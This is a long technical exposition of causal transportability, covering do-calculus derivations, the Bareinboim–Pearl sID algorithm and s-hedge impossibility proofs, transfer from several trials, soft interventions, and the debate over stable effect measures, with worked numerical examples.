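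The derivation starts in the same way but cannot use Rule 3 on P(z | do(x), s*), because the drug does affect cholesterol. It uses Rule 2:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)                             meaning of S
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)   probability
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*)       Rule 1
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | x, s*)           Rule 2
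              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)              meaning of S
```

The Rule 1 step requires checking two paths. Conditioning on Z blocks S → Z → Y but opens S → Z ← X → Y, which is blocked only because we also condition on X. Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 definition of S-admissibility left out X, so cholesterol (Z) would fail that test here. The 2014 definition includes X.

Rule 2 requires that nothing confounds the drug X and cholesterol Z. After the arrows out of X are deleted, the only path left between them runs from X through the hidden factor and Y to Z. This path is blocked because its arrows meet at Y.

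Let y stand for staying free of heart disease and z = 1 for low cholesterol. Suppose 80% of treated people with low cholesterol stay free of the disease, and 30% of those whose cholesterol remains high do. In the trial, 60% of treated people reached low cholesterol, so the share who stayed free of the disease was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. In the later population, only 20% of those who take the drug have low cholesterol, so the estimated share under treatment is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

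Using the overall distribution of cholesterol as weights would give the wrong answer. Suppose half the later population takes the drug and nobody has low cholesterol without it. Then 10% of the whole population has low cholesterol, and weighting by that figure would give 0.35. The weights also change with the treatment level, so comparing treatment with no treatment requires computing each side with its own weights and then subtracting.

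P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among trial participants who received x and then had cholesterol z. The effect of setting cholesterol to z is a different quantity, and the formula does not use it, so the trial does not have to manipulate cholesterol.

If a hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the Rule 2 step fails. Pearl and Bareinboim mention the remedy of running a second randomised experiment in the target that measures only the drug's effect on cholesterol. Its result, P*(z | do(x)), replaces P*(z | x) in the formula. This costs more than observing people but avoids repeating the long trial of heart disease. The remedy does not work if cholesterol and heart disease share a hidden cause, because then the Rule 1 step fails and P(y | do(x), z) no longer carries over.

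The investigator needs the original trial only if the diagram has an arrow directly from the drug to the disease. In the 2011 paper's version of this example, the drug affects the disease only through cholesterol. The investigator can then identify the effect from the target's own records using Pearl's front-door method, which estimates the link from drug to cholesterol and the link from cholesterol to disease separately and combines them. The effect is therefore trivially transportable. The 2014 version adds the direct arrow because the drug can also act in other ways, and the front-door method then fails because drug and disease are confounded.

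### Repeating the steps on a longer diagram

Both derivations turn a question about Y into a question about a variable nearer to the treatment. The 2014 paper's Theorem 3 makes this into a procedure that an investigator can repeat. The effect of X on Y is transportable if any one of these conditions holds:

1. It is trivially transportable.
2. There is an S-admissible set Z, which X may influence, and P*(z | do(x)) is transportable. The formula is then Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x)).
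3. There is a set W such that, once W is known, X gives no further information about Y, and P*(w | do(x)) is transportable. The formula is then Σ_w P*(y | w) · P*(w | do(x)).

Conditions 2 and 3 each leave a new effect to transport, so the investigator applies the theorem again. The process must end because the diagram is finite and has no loops. For any variable Z that X does not influence, P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z).

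To see the theorem at work, insert a step between the drug and cholesterol. Let W record whether the drug has suppressed a certain liver enzyme:

```
X → W → Z → Y    X → Y    S → Z    X ↔ W    X ↔ Y
```

The two hidden causes are separate. The mediator formula no longer works, because the hidden cause of X and W also confounds the drug with cholesterol. The theorem avoids this problem in three steps.

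First, Z is S-admissible for the same reasons as before, so condition 2 leaves P*(z | do(x)) to transport. Then condition 3 applies with Z as the outcome, because every path from the drug to cholesterol either passes through W or has arrows that meet at Y:

P(z | do(x), w, s*) = P(z | w, s*) = P*(z | w).

This is Rule 3, in the case where its exception matters. The drug influences W, so the arrows into X stay in the diagram during the test, and W has to block the path through the hidden cause as well. That leaves P*(w | do(x)). The S-node points at cholesterol, which comes after the enzyme, so the empty set is S-admissible and the drug's effect on the enzyme transfers directly. The result is

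P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P*(z | w) · P(w | do(x)).

Suppose a trial shows that the drug suppresses the enzyme in half of those who receive it. In the target, 50% of people with a suppressed enzyme have low cholesterol, compared with 10% of the rest. As before, the probability of staying free of the disease is 0.8 with low cholesterol and 0.3 without it. If everyone in the target took the drug, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% would reach low cholesterol, and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% would stay free of the disease. Now suppose the enzyme is suppressed in 80% of those who choose to take the drug, because the hidden cause makes both suppression and taking the drug more likely. The mediator formula would then give 51%, because it uses this 80% instead of the trial's 50%.

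Pearl and Bareinboim derive the same formula and point out how little data it needs. No experiment has to measure W, Z and Y together, so one trial can record cholesterol and heart disease while another records only the enzyme. In the target, the investigator needs to know how the enzyme relates to cholesterol, but not who takes the drug or who falls ill.

Their hardest example has seven variables and two S-nodes, one at Z and one at a variable U. The formula is

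P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P*(z | w) · Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) · P*(t).

The innermost sum has the same form as the age formula, with W as the outcome and T as the variable fixed before treatment. Investigators don't need to measure V or U, even though U's mechanism may differ between the two systems. They can therefore use the diagram to decide what to record in each system before collecting any data.

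The same economy is available when no experiment is involved. In 2011, Pearl and Bareinboim considered a classifier that predicts X from Y, in a diagram where the only mechanism that may differ is the one that sets Z1 from Z2. The joint distribution of all four variables in the target is

P(y | z2, x) · P(x | z1) · P(z2) · P*(z1 | z2).

Only the last term has to come from the target, so an investigator can compute a new classifier for the target without observing X or Y there. This is useful when labelling new cases by hand is expensive. The investigator still needs a selection diagram to establish which term has changed.

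### An effect that the recursive test misses

Theorem 3 gives sufficient conditions, so when none of them holds the question remains open. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, give a diagram where the theorem fails to recognise a transportable effect, and construct a complete algorithm that does recognise it. The diagram is a chain with three hidden common causes and an S-node at V:

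```
X → Z → W → V → Y    S → V    X ↔ Z    X ↔ Y    V ↔ Y
```

The target's observations do not identify the effect, because X and Z are confounded. No S-admissible set exists either, because only conditioning on V blocks S → V → Y, and doing so opens the path through the hidden cause of V and Y. Condition 3 fails because nothing in the diagram can block the path through the hidden cause of X and Y.

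Yet do-calculus can still separate S from do:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | do(x), w, s*) · P(w | do(x), s*)       probability
              = Σ_w P(y | do(x), w, s*) · P(w | do(x))           Rule 1
              = Σ_w P(y | do(x), do(w), s*) · P(w | do(x))       Rule 2
              = Σ_w P(y | do(w), s*) · P(w | do(x))              Rule 3
              = Σ_w [Σ_z P*(y | w, z) · P*(z)] · P(w | do(x))    adjusting for Z
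```

The source experiment supplies the effect of X on W, which lies upstream of the S-node. The target's observations supply the effect of W on Y, because Z blocks all confounding between W and Y. Theorem 3 lacks the Rule 2 step, which replaces observing w with setting w and so adds a second do to the expression. Rule 3 can remove do(x) from the term that contains S only after this step.

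## The complete algorithm and proofs that transfer is impossible

When an investigator cannot derive a transport formula, there may be none, or the investigator may not have tried the right sequence of rules. The recursive test does not distinguish these two cases, as the chain from X to Y showed. To tell them apart, Bareinboim and Pearl needed a way to prove that transfer is impossible and an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists.

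### Two pairs that match on all the data

The definition of transportability covers every pair of causal models that fits the selection diagram, so a single counterexample shows that an effect is not transportable. Bareinboim and Pearl look for two source-target pairs that agree on the source observations, the results of every possible source experiment and the target observations, but differ in the target effect. Any formula would have the same inputs for both pairs and give the same number, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

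The argument about drug records without age had the same form, but those two models only had to match on one set of observations. Here each pair of models must also match on every source experiment, which makes the proofs harder. Bareinboim and Pearl also require every combination of values to have positive probability, so that the disagreement cannot come from a combination that never occurs.

The smallest diagram that rules out transfer has two observed variables:

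```
X → Y    X ↔ Y    S → Y
```

Let the hidden common cause U be a fair coin, and let X = U. Let N be separate noise that equals 1 with probability 0.1. The expression "a xor b" equals 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Now take two possible targets:

```
First target:   Y = U xor N
Second target:  Y = X xor N
```

When nobody intervenes, X always equals U, so the two targets produce identical records. In both, half the cases have x = 1, and Y matches X in 90% of cases. An intervention on X breaks its link with U. In the first target, Y still follows U, so P*(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In the second, Y follows X, so the same probability is 0.9.

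Giving both targets the same source completes the two pairs and ensures that they agree on all source observations and experiments. The source can use any rule for Y, such as Y = X xor U xor N, because the S-node at Y means that the source's rule need not resemble the target's. Source experiments show how Y responds to X in the source, but even an investigator who knew all of the source's equations could not tell whether the target's Y follows X or U.

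Bareinboim and Pearl's version of this proof has no noise term, and Y always equals 1 in the target's records, so the proof violates their requirement of positive probabilities. Adding the noise term N fixes this. Their text also assigns the two effects to the wrong models, although the truth table beside it is correct.

The target's records still limit the answer. In 45% of cases x and y are both 1, and these would keep y = 1 if X were 1 for everyone. The 5% with x = 1 and y = 0 would keep y = 0. The other half have x = 0, and the records don't show how they would respond to x = 1. The effect therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95.

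A difference upstream of the outcome can also prevent transfer. Suppose X affects Y only through W, while X and W share a hidden cause and the S-node points at W. With the same coins, the effect of X on W is undetermined. If Y copies W with a little noise, the effect on Y is undetermined too, even though both systems share the mechanism for Y. Checking the outcome's mechanism is therefore enough only when the intervention sets all of Y's direct causes. In that case only Y's own mechanism matters, and the effect is transportable whenever no S-node points at Y.

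### How the algorithm works

Bareinboim and Pearl call their algorithm sID, after ID, an earlier algorithm for identifying effects within a single system. It takes as inputs the treatment and outcome variables, the selection diagram, the target's observational distribution and the distributions from source experiments. It returns either a transport formula or a pair of graphs that show why none exists. Investigators can run it before they collect any data, because its decisions depend only on the diagram.

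In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Ignore every variable that has no causal route to the outcome once X is set.
2. Remove X and split the remaining variables into components. Two variables belong to the same component if a chain of double-headed arrows connects them.
3. Write the target effect as a product with one factor for each component, then sum over every variable in the product except the outcome. Each factor is the probability of the component's variables when all the other variables are set by intervention.
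4. For each factor, check whether source experiments can supply it. They can if no S-node points into the component.
5. Check whether the target's observations can supply it, which is an ordinary identification problem.
6. If every factor has a supplier, combine them into a formula. If any factor has none, report failure.

The product in step 3 is valid because the hidden causes in different components are independent. When every variable outside a component is held fixed, only that component's hidden causes can make its variables vary. Splitting the problem also lets different parts of the answer come from the two systems.

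*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a simple way to carry out step 5, which is the hard part. The investigator tries to "fix" the variables outside the component one at a time, which means deleting all arrows into them, including double-headed ones. A variable is fixable if none of its descendants is connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. Such a descendant would be associated with the variable through both causation and confounding, and this method could not separate the two. The target's observations supply the factor if and only if the investigator can fix every variable outside the component.

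Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, so it can never make another variable unfixable. The investigator can fix any eligible variable at each stage without going back to try a different order. This is why the procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm uses an older version of this procedure and adds only the check for S-nodes.

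### A diagram where it succeeds

The chain that defeated the recursive test was

```
X → Z → W → V → Y    S → V    X ↔ Z    X ↔ Y    V ↔ Y
```

Every variable has a directed path to Y, so step 1 removes nothing. Deleting X leaves three components: {Z}, {W} and {V, Y}.

The target's observations cannot determine P(z | do(x)), because X and Z share a hidden cause. But no S-node points at Z, so we can take this distribution from the source experiment.

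Either system can supply the factor for W. The 2012 version of the algorithm checks the source first and returns P(w | do(x), do(z)), which requires an experiment that sets both X and Z. The pseudocode Bareinboim and Pearl published in 2013 checks the target first and returns a quantity that simplifies to P*(w | z), which is also correct but requires no experiment.

The S-node points at V, so the source cannot supply the factor for V and Y. To get it from the target, the investigator has to fix X, Z and W. Z is not fixable at first, because Y is one of its descendants and the chain Z ↔ X ↔ Y connects them. W is fixable, since it has no double-headed arrows. Fixing W deletes the arrow from Z to W, which leaves Z with no descendants, so Z is now fixable, and then X is too. Fixing all three and summing over V gives Σ_z′ P*(y | w, z′) · P*(z′), where the prime distinguishes this sum over Z from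 the one in the first factor. The complete formula is

```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Σ_w P(z | do(x)) · P*(w | z) · Σ_z′ P*(y | w, z′) · P*(z′)
```

This agrees with the earlier derivation by do-calculus, except that it computes the effect of X on W in two stages.

Suppose the source experiment shows that setting x = 1 produces z = 1 in 80% of cases. In the target, z = 1 in half the cases, and w = 1 in 90% of cases with z = 1 and 10% of those with z = 0. The target's records also show how often y = 1:

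| | z = 1 | z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **w = 1** | 80% | 40% |
| **w = 0** | 60% | 20% |

Setting x = 1 would produce w = 1 in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. Averaging each row over the target's distribution of Z gives y = 1 in 60% of cases when W is set to 1, and in 40% when it is set to 0. The target effect is therefore 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4, or about 55%.

The formula that Bareinboim and Pearl printed for this diagram in 2012 gives 62%. Its last factor, P*(v | w) · P*(y | v, w), omits the average over Z and so counts all of the association between W and Y as causal. Some of it is not, because X influences W through Z and shares a hidden cause with Y. Following the algorithm's steps produces the average, so the mistake is only in the worked example.

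### A diagram where it fails

Return to the drug X, cholesterol Z and heart disease Y, and suppose that cholesterol and heart disease also have a hidden common cause:

```
X → Z → Y    X → Y    S → Z    X ↔ Y    Z ↔ Y
```

Removing X leaves a single component that contains Z and Y. The S-node points at Z, so the algorithm cannot compute the factor from source experiments. It could use the target's observations only if X were fixable, and X is not, because Y is a descendant of X and shares a hidden cause with it. The algorithm therefore stops and returns two graphs, one with all three variables and the other with just Z and Y.

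These graphs contain a structure called an s-hedge, which consists of a larger graph F and a smaller graph F′ inside it. Both have the following properties:

- double-headed arrows connect all of the graph's variables;
- each variable has at most one child within the graph;
- an S-node points at one or more of the variables.

Only F includes a treatment variable. F and F′ have the same roots, which are the variables with no children in the graph. Each root must be the outcome or have a causal path to the outcome that stays open when X is set. In the cholesterol example, F is X → Z → Y and F′ is Z → Y, together with their double-headed arrows and the S-node. In the smallest diagram, F contains X and Y, and F′ contains only Y.

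Without the S-nodes, this structure is a hedge, which Shpitser and Pearl introduced in 2006 for identification within a single system. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) explains that whenever a hedge is present, two causal models exist with the same observations but different effects. The target's observations are therefore not enough to determine the effect, and because F′ contains an S-node, source experiments cannot supply the missing information.

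The investigator may have to delete some arrows from the returned graphs to obtain the s-hedge. Here X has two children, so the investigator must delete X → Y. The ordinary ID algorithm has the same complication, and *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) gives a systematic way to build, from that algorithm's output, a structure that always contains a hedge.

A counterexample is harder to construct here than for the smallest diagram. The S-node points at cholesterol, so each pair must use the same rule for heart disease in its source and its target. If the two pairs have different rules for heart disease, source experiments might reveal the difference. Bareinboim and Pearl's solution is to hide it with an extra coin in the source. In the following version, adapted from theirs, U1, U2 and U3 are fair coins, N is again 1 with probability 0.1, and X = U1 everywhere:

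| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Z in the source** | X xor U2 xor U3 | U2 xor U3 |
| **Z in the target** | X xor U2 | U2 |
| **Y in both systems** | Z xor U1 xor U2 xor N | Z xor U2 xor N |

In both sources, X, Z and Y look like three independent fair coins. If an experimenter sets any of them, the others still look like independent fair coins, so no source experiment can distinguish the two pairs. In both targets' records, X and Z also look like independent fair coins, and Y equals the noise N, so y = 1 in 10% of cases.

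Setting X in the target reveals the difference. In the first pair, U1's influence on Y normally cancels X's influence through Z. Setting X breaks its link with U1, so the two influences no longer cancel, and y = 1 in 50% of cases. In the second pair, X has no effect on Y, so y = 1 still occurs in 10% of cases.

The general proof uses the same method for any s-hedge. Almost every variable in F is the xor of its causes. In the second pair, the variables in F′ do not depend on causes outside F′. Wherever an S-node points into F′, the source's mechanism includes an extra coin flip, so the two pairs give the same results in every source experiment.

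### What the results guarantee

The algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns gives the correct target effect for every pair of causal models that fits the selection diagram. It is also complete, meaning that if it fails, no other method could find a formula from the same information, because two such pairs agree on all the data but disagree on the effect.

This implies that do-calculus is complete. Each step of the algorithm uses only the three rules and ordinary probability, so any formula it finds can also be derived in do-calculus. This proves the converse of the reduction theorem.

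The proofs cover effects of the form P*(y | do(x)), where X and Y can be single variables or sets, but not effects within a subgroup, such as P*(y | do(x), z). The definition of transportability allows experiments on any set of source variables, so a formula may require an experiment that nobody has run. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, extend the completeness results to several sources and restricted sets of experiments.

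One published consequence needs correcting. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 article states that an effect is transportable if and only if no s-hedge exists for any subset of the treatments and outcomes. Shpitser shows that the corresponding statement about ordinary hedges is false, and a small diagram shows that the transport version is false as well:

```
X2 → X1 → Y    X2 ↔ X1    S → X1
```

The effect of setting X2 alone is not transportable, because X2 and X1 form the smallest impossible diagram upstream of Y. But if the intervention sets both X1 and X2, the confounding between them no longer matters, and the effect is P*(y | x1). The published criterion would reject this effect because of the s-hedge for X2, but the algorithm correctly accepts it. For ordinary identification, Shpitser corrects the criterion by looking for a hedge only for the effect in question, and he confirms that the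 ID algorithm is sound and complete.

### What "complete" does not promise

The guarantees depend on some strong conditions, the first of which is that the investigator assumes nothing about the form of the functions. A failure therefore means that some functions fit the same diagram and data but give different effects, and those functions may be as contrived as the xor rules above. Investigators who can justify a stronger assumption, such as linearity, may still get an answer.

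The diagram must also be correct. Suppose Y = X xor N in the source and Y = U xor N in the target, with X = U in both, and the investigator leaves out the S-node at Y. The algorithm then returns the source's effect, P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.9, although the true value in the target is 0.5. The two systems produce identical observational data, so comparing those data would not reveal the mistake.

The theory also treats the records from each system as independent draws from one distribution. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) argue that standard causal models build in this assumption, and propose a more general framework that covers data such as time series.

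Finally, the results concern exact probabilities, but investigators have only samples. In the successful example, 5% of the target's records have w = 1 and z = 0, but the table entry for that combination, 40%, gets 37% of the weight in the final answer. With 1,000 records, that entry is estimated from about 50 cases, so its standard error is about seven percentage points. If W always equalled Z in the target, no records would have this combination and overlap would fail, but the algorithm would still return the formula.

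Completeness also guarantees only that the algorithm will find a formula, and another formula may give a more precise estimate. The 2012 and 2013 versions give the same answer for the chain when the probabilities are exact. With samples, one version uses source experiments to estimate the link from Z to W, and the other uses target records. Their answers will then usually differ, and which is more accurate depends on how much data each system provides. Bareinboim and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that estimates can still suffer from finite samples, misspecified statistical models and biased selection of cases.

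## Transfer with fewer experiments, several sources or an unknown diagram

The complete algorithm assumes that researchers have a diagram they trust and one source in which they can run any experiment. In practice they usually have less, but sometimes they have more, such as a second trial or some knowledge of how the causes of an outcome combine.

### Two trials that fail alone and succeed together

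When experiments are limited, Bareinboim and Pearl list the variables that researchers have manipulated in each source. A transport formula may contain a term with do only if those experiments can supply it. All the sources share one causal diagram, but each has its own S-nodes, which mark where it may differ from the target.

Suppose the drug X affects heart disease Y only through cholesterol Z. One hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, and another influences both who takes it and who falls ill. New York is the target, and Los Angeles and Boston have each run a trial of the drug:

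```
X → Z → Y    X ↔ Z    X ↔ Y
Los Angeles:  S → Y
Boston:       S → Z
```

Los Angeles has different hospitals from New York, so the same cholesterol level may lead to a different rate of disease there. People in Boston eat differently, which may change how the drug affects cholesterol.

Removing X leaves two components, {Z} and {Y}. New York's records cannot supply the factor for either, because of the hidden factors. The Los Angeles trial can supply only the factor for Z, and the Boston trial only the factor for Y. With either trial alone the effect is not transportable. With both, it is

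P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(z | do(x)) · P_Boston(y | do(x), z).

Suppose the trials found the following among people who received the drug:

| | Los Angeles | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached low cholesterol** | 60% | 30% |
| **Stayed healthy, if cholesterol was low** | 80% | 90% |
| **Stayed healthy, if cholesterol was high** | 30% | 50% |
| **Stayed healthy overall** | 60% | 62% |

If everyone in New York took the drug, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% would stay healthy. This is higher than the overall figure in either trial, so no weighted average of the two could produce it. Meta-analysis usually takes such an average. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that it pools the results of different studies by standard statistical procedures, such as giving more weight to the more precise studies.

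The choice of which variable to manipulate also matters. If the Boston researchers had manipulated cholesterol instead of the drug, they would have learned P(y | do(z)), which would have worked equally well. The same change in Los Angeles would have made the analysis fail, because an experiment that sets cholesterol cannot show how the drug changes it.

Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm for this setting is also complete. For each factor, it checks every source and every listed experiment. When two sources can supply the same factor, researchers can combine the two estimates into a more precise one, or compare them to test the diagram. A disagreement too large for chance means the diagram is wrong, perhaps because it lacks an S-node.

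### Soft interventions

The operator do(x) gives everyone the same value of X, but many real policies don't. A doctor may prescribe a drug only to older patients, or a city may assign places on a programme by lottery. A soft intervention replaces the function that sets X with one that may depend on other variables and on chance, and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Ordinary do(x) is the special case in which the new function is constant.

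In the age diagram, a policy is easy to transport. Let σ(x | z) be the probability that the policy assigns treatment x to someone of age z. Then

P*(y; σ) = Σ_z P*(z) · Σ_x σ(x | z) · P(y | do(x), z).

If New York, where 80% of people are old, gave the original drug only to the young, 42% would recover (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), compared with 50% if everyone took it. The formula needs trial results only for treatments that the policy would assign, so evaluating a policy that withholds the drug from people over 80 does not require knowing how they would respond to it.

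Other policies are harder to transport than a fixed treatment. In the proxy diagram, language skill Z reflects age, which is unrecorded, and the overall effect of the drug transfers from Los Angeles to New York without adjustment. But if New York gives the drug only to proficient people, the outcome depends on how proficient people respond, which does not transfer. In the earlier example, half of New Yorkers are old and proficient, 30% are young and proficient, and 20% are young and not proficient. Under this policy, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 63% would recover. An investigator who used the Los Angeles recovery rates for each skill level would predict 48%.

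*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a necessary and sufficient graphical condition for transporting the effect of a soft intervention, and an algorithm that finds the formula. The results also cover source experiments that used soft interventions, so usable data can come from a trial that assigned treatment by a rule or an experiment that replaced a network's activation with its value on a randomly chosen input.

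Their derivations use σ-calculus, which has three rules similar to those of do-calculus. Under the second rule, P(y | x, w) is the same for two different ways of setting X if, in both altered systems, W blocks every path between X and Y that remains after the arrows out of X are deleted. Correa and Bareinboim proved that σ-calculus is complete for this problem.

### Stable effect measures and Russian roulette

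All of these results allow the functions to take any form. Anders Huitfeldt, an epidemiologist, and his co-authors argue that this ignores useful knowledge. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) contrasts transferring a distribution of outcomes with transferring an effect measure, which is a number that compares outcomes with and without treatment, such as the ratio of the two death rates. Investigators who transfer the distribution must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, whereas those who transfer an effect measure need to account only for whatever changes the size of the effect. For instance, the side effects of codeine may depend on a gene involved in metabolising the drug, and it might be enough to know how common each variant is.

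Huitfeldt's blog post *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019) illustrates the idea with an imaginary trial in Russia. Over a year, 1% of those who do not play Russian roulette die, compared with 18% of those who play once. In Norway nobody plays, and 0.5% of people die each year. The predicted death rate if all Norwegians played depends on which measure stays constant:

| Measure | Value in Russia | Predicted deaths in Norway |
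|---|---|---|
| Ratio of death rates | 18 | 9% |
| Odds ratio (ratio of deaths per survivor) | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Ratio of survival rates | about 5/6 | 17.1% |
| Difference in death rates | 17 points | 17.5% |

Huitfeldt argues that the survival ratio is the right choice because it corresponds to the physical fact that five of the six chambers are empty. The difference in death rates gives a similar answer here only because few people in either country die of other causes.

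The choice matters more when the baseline risks are far apart. In another of his examples, a drug raises the rate of allergic reactions from 1% to 2%, and a doctor is considering it for a patient with a peanut allergy, whose risk is already 10%. Doubling that risk gives 20%, while applying the survival ratio gives 10.9%, which makes sense if the drug causes reactions only in the roughly 1% of people who are sensitive to it.

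For a treatment that protects people, the reasoning is reversed. If the treatment never kills anyone, the ratio of death rates equals the probability that someone who would die without it still dies with it, so Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend that ratio for protective treatments. For harmful treatments they recommend the survival ratio, which equals the probability that someone who would survive without the treatment still survives with it, provided the treatment never saves anyone. Mindel Sheps had proposed much the same in 1958, and *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) describes biological conditions under which her preferred ratio is stable.

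A plain selection diagram for the roulette trial is X → Y ← S, since the causes of death differ between the countries. If some Norwegians played for reasons unrelated to their health, researchers could estimate the effect from Norway's records. But nobody there plays, so the diagram gives no prediction. Huitfeldt complains that this approach "throws the baby out with the bathwater".

### Adding the mechanism to the diagram

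Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that the plain diagram is too coarse. In their version of the example, Los Angeles runs the trial, and 17.5% of players die compared with 1% of the others. New York has banned the game and has a death rate of 5%. They split the causes of death into bad luck in the game (B) and everything else (H), and write down how the two combine:

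```
S → H    H → Y    B → Y    X → Y
Y = H or (X and B)
```

Let Y0 be whether a person would die without playing, and Y1 whether the same person would die if made to play. By the equation, Y0 = H and Y1 = (Y0 or B). The cities differ only in H, so given Y0, Y1 does not depend on the city. So in both cities the game kills the same share, p, of those who would otherwise survive. In Los Angeles, 0.175 = 0.01 + 0.99p, so p = 1/6. In New York, 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6 = 20.8% of people would die if made to play.

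Do-calculus cannot produce this result, because the arrows do not record the word "or".

The refined diagram also shows the assumptions behind the prediction. B has no S-node because we assume that revolvers have the same number of chambers in both cities. H and B have no arrow or hidden cause between them because we assume that bad luck is unrelated to health.

Cinelli and Pearl tested the approach on three real trials of vitamin A for young children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 98.9% of children survived without the supplement and 99.2% with it. In West Java, 95.4% survived without it. Cinelli and Pearl assumed that vitamin A never kills a child and predicted from the Aceh trial that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive, with a 95% credible interval of 95.6% to 97.5%. In fact, 96.8% survived.

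This is some evidence for using the ratio of death rates when a treatment is protective. Adding Aceh's improvement of 0.3 percentage points to West Java's baseline would have given only 95.7%. But deaths were so rare that a constant odds ratio would have predicted almost the same figure as a constant ratio of death rates, so the test could not distinguish between them.

The argument fails if many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect. Where measles is common, a child who would die without the supplement probably has measles, and vitamin A might help, but where measles is rare, the child is more likely to die of something else. The share of deaths that vitamin A prevents then differs between regions, even if it works on measles in the same way. Cinelli and Pearl point this out and advise caution in populations where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of death.

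### What remains in dispute

Huitfeldt has since accepted that a causal diagram can express the knowledge he had in mind, so the mathematics is no longer in dispute, though he still doubts that a diagram is the easiest way to express it. The larger question is what investigators can realistically know. Cinelli and Pearl don't address how scientists would learn an equation like the one for roulette. Huitfeldt and colleagues think it is rarely plausible that researchers have measured all the causes of an outcome that differ between two populations. Their own method also needs strong assumptions. It applies only to outcomes with two values and generally requires that the treatment never helps some people while harming others.

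One of Huitfeldt and colleagues' examples against selection diagrams is weaker than it looks. In the example, a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men, and researchers want to know whether this holds for women. According to Huitfeldt and colleagues, the researchers can't conclude anything from the diagram unless they have measured every relevant difference between men and women. But if the researchers believe that homeopathy does nothing, they can delete the arrow from treatment to outcome. Rule 3 of do-calculus then gives P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y), whatever else differs.

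If the researchers know only that the average effect in men was zero, the result may not hold for women under either approach. Suppose 10% of men would develop heart disease without the treatment. The treatment prevents 45% of these cases but causes the disease in 5% of the other men, so each effect changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points and they cancel. If the same two percentages apply to women, but only 5% of women would develop the disease without the treatment, prevention lowers their rate by 2.25 points and new cases raise it by 4.75, for a net increase of 2.5 points.

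Huitfeldt was right that a plain selection diagram can miss obviously sound transfers. But an effect measure is stable only when some mechanism keeps it stable, and writing down that mechanism shows when the measure is no longer reliable.

### Bounds when there is no exact formula

Suppose New York's statistician is not willing to assume that the game never saves anyone. There is now a second unknown, q, the share saved among those who would otherwise die:

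```
Los Angeles:  0.175 = 0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.99 × p
New York:     deaths = 0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × p
```

As q goes from 0 to 1, p rises only from 16.7% to 17.7% in the first equation, and the predicted death rate in New York under the policy falls from 20.8% to 16.8%. The policy would therefore raise the death rate by at least 11.8 percentage points. Cinelli and Pearl show that the width of such an interval usually depends only on the baseline risks. Here the width is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about four points.

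A second trial can replace the missing assumption. If 25% of players and 10% of non-players die in a Chicago trial, the two trials give two equations for p and q, and the only solution is q = 0 and p = 1/6. The second trial can also show that the cities do not share the same p and q. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, the solution would be q = −1.03, which is impossible.

In practice, this method needs large trials whose baseline risks differ widely. Even in this example, an error of one percentage point in the death rate of Chicago's players would change q by 11 points.

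Bounds are also available when investigators know nothing about the functions. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the data confine it to an interval, narrower than 0 to 1, that is valid for every collection of causal models that fits the diagrams. The effect in the smallest diagram where exact transport is impossible meets this definition, since the target's records placed it between 0.45 and 0.95. For harder cases, the paper gives an algorithm that splits the effect into components, much as the exact algorithm does, and returns expressions for the bounds.

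The two-trial example shows why splitting helps. Without the Boston trial, we would still know from the Los Angeles trial that 60% of treated people would reach low cholesterol. Suppose New York's records show that 36% of people have low cholesterol and are healthy, 30% have high cholesterol and are healthy, and 60% have high cholesterol in total. Setting everyone's cholesterol to low would leave the 36% as they are, but the records don't show how the 60% would respond. So between 36% and 96% would be healthy. By the same reasoning, setting everyone's cholesterol to high gives between 30% and 70%. The share of people who would be healthy if treated therefore lies between 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 34% and 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 86%. Adding the Boston trial narrows this range to 74%.

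A range this wide can still help someone choose between treatments. If another treatment would keep at most 30% of New Yorkers healthy, there is no reason to try it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses bounds this way for an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and learns from the result. The agent explores only the actions that the source data have not ruled out.

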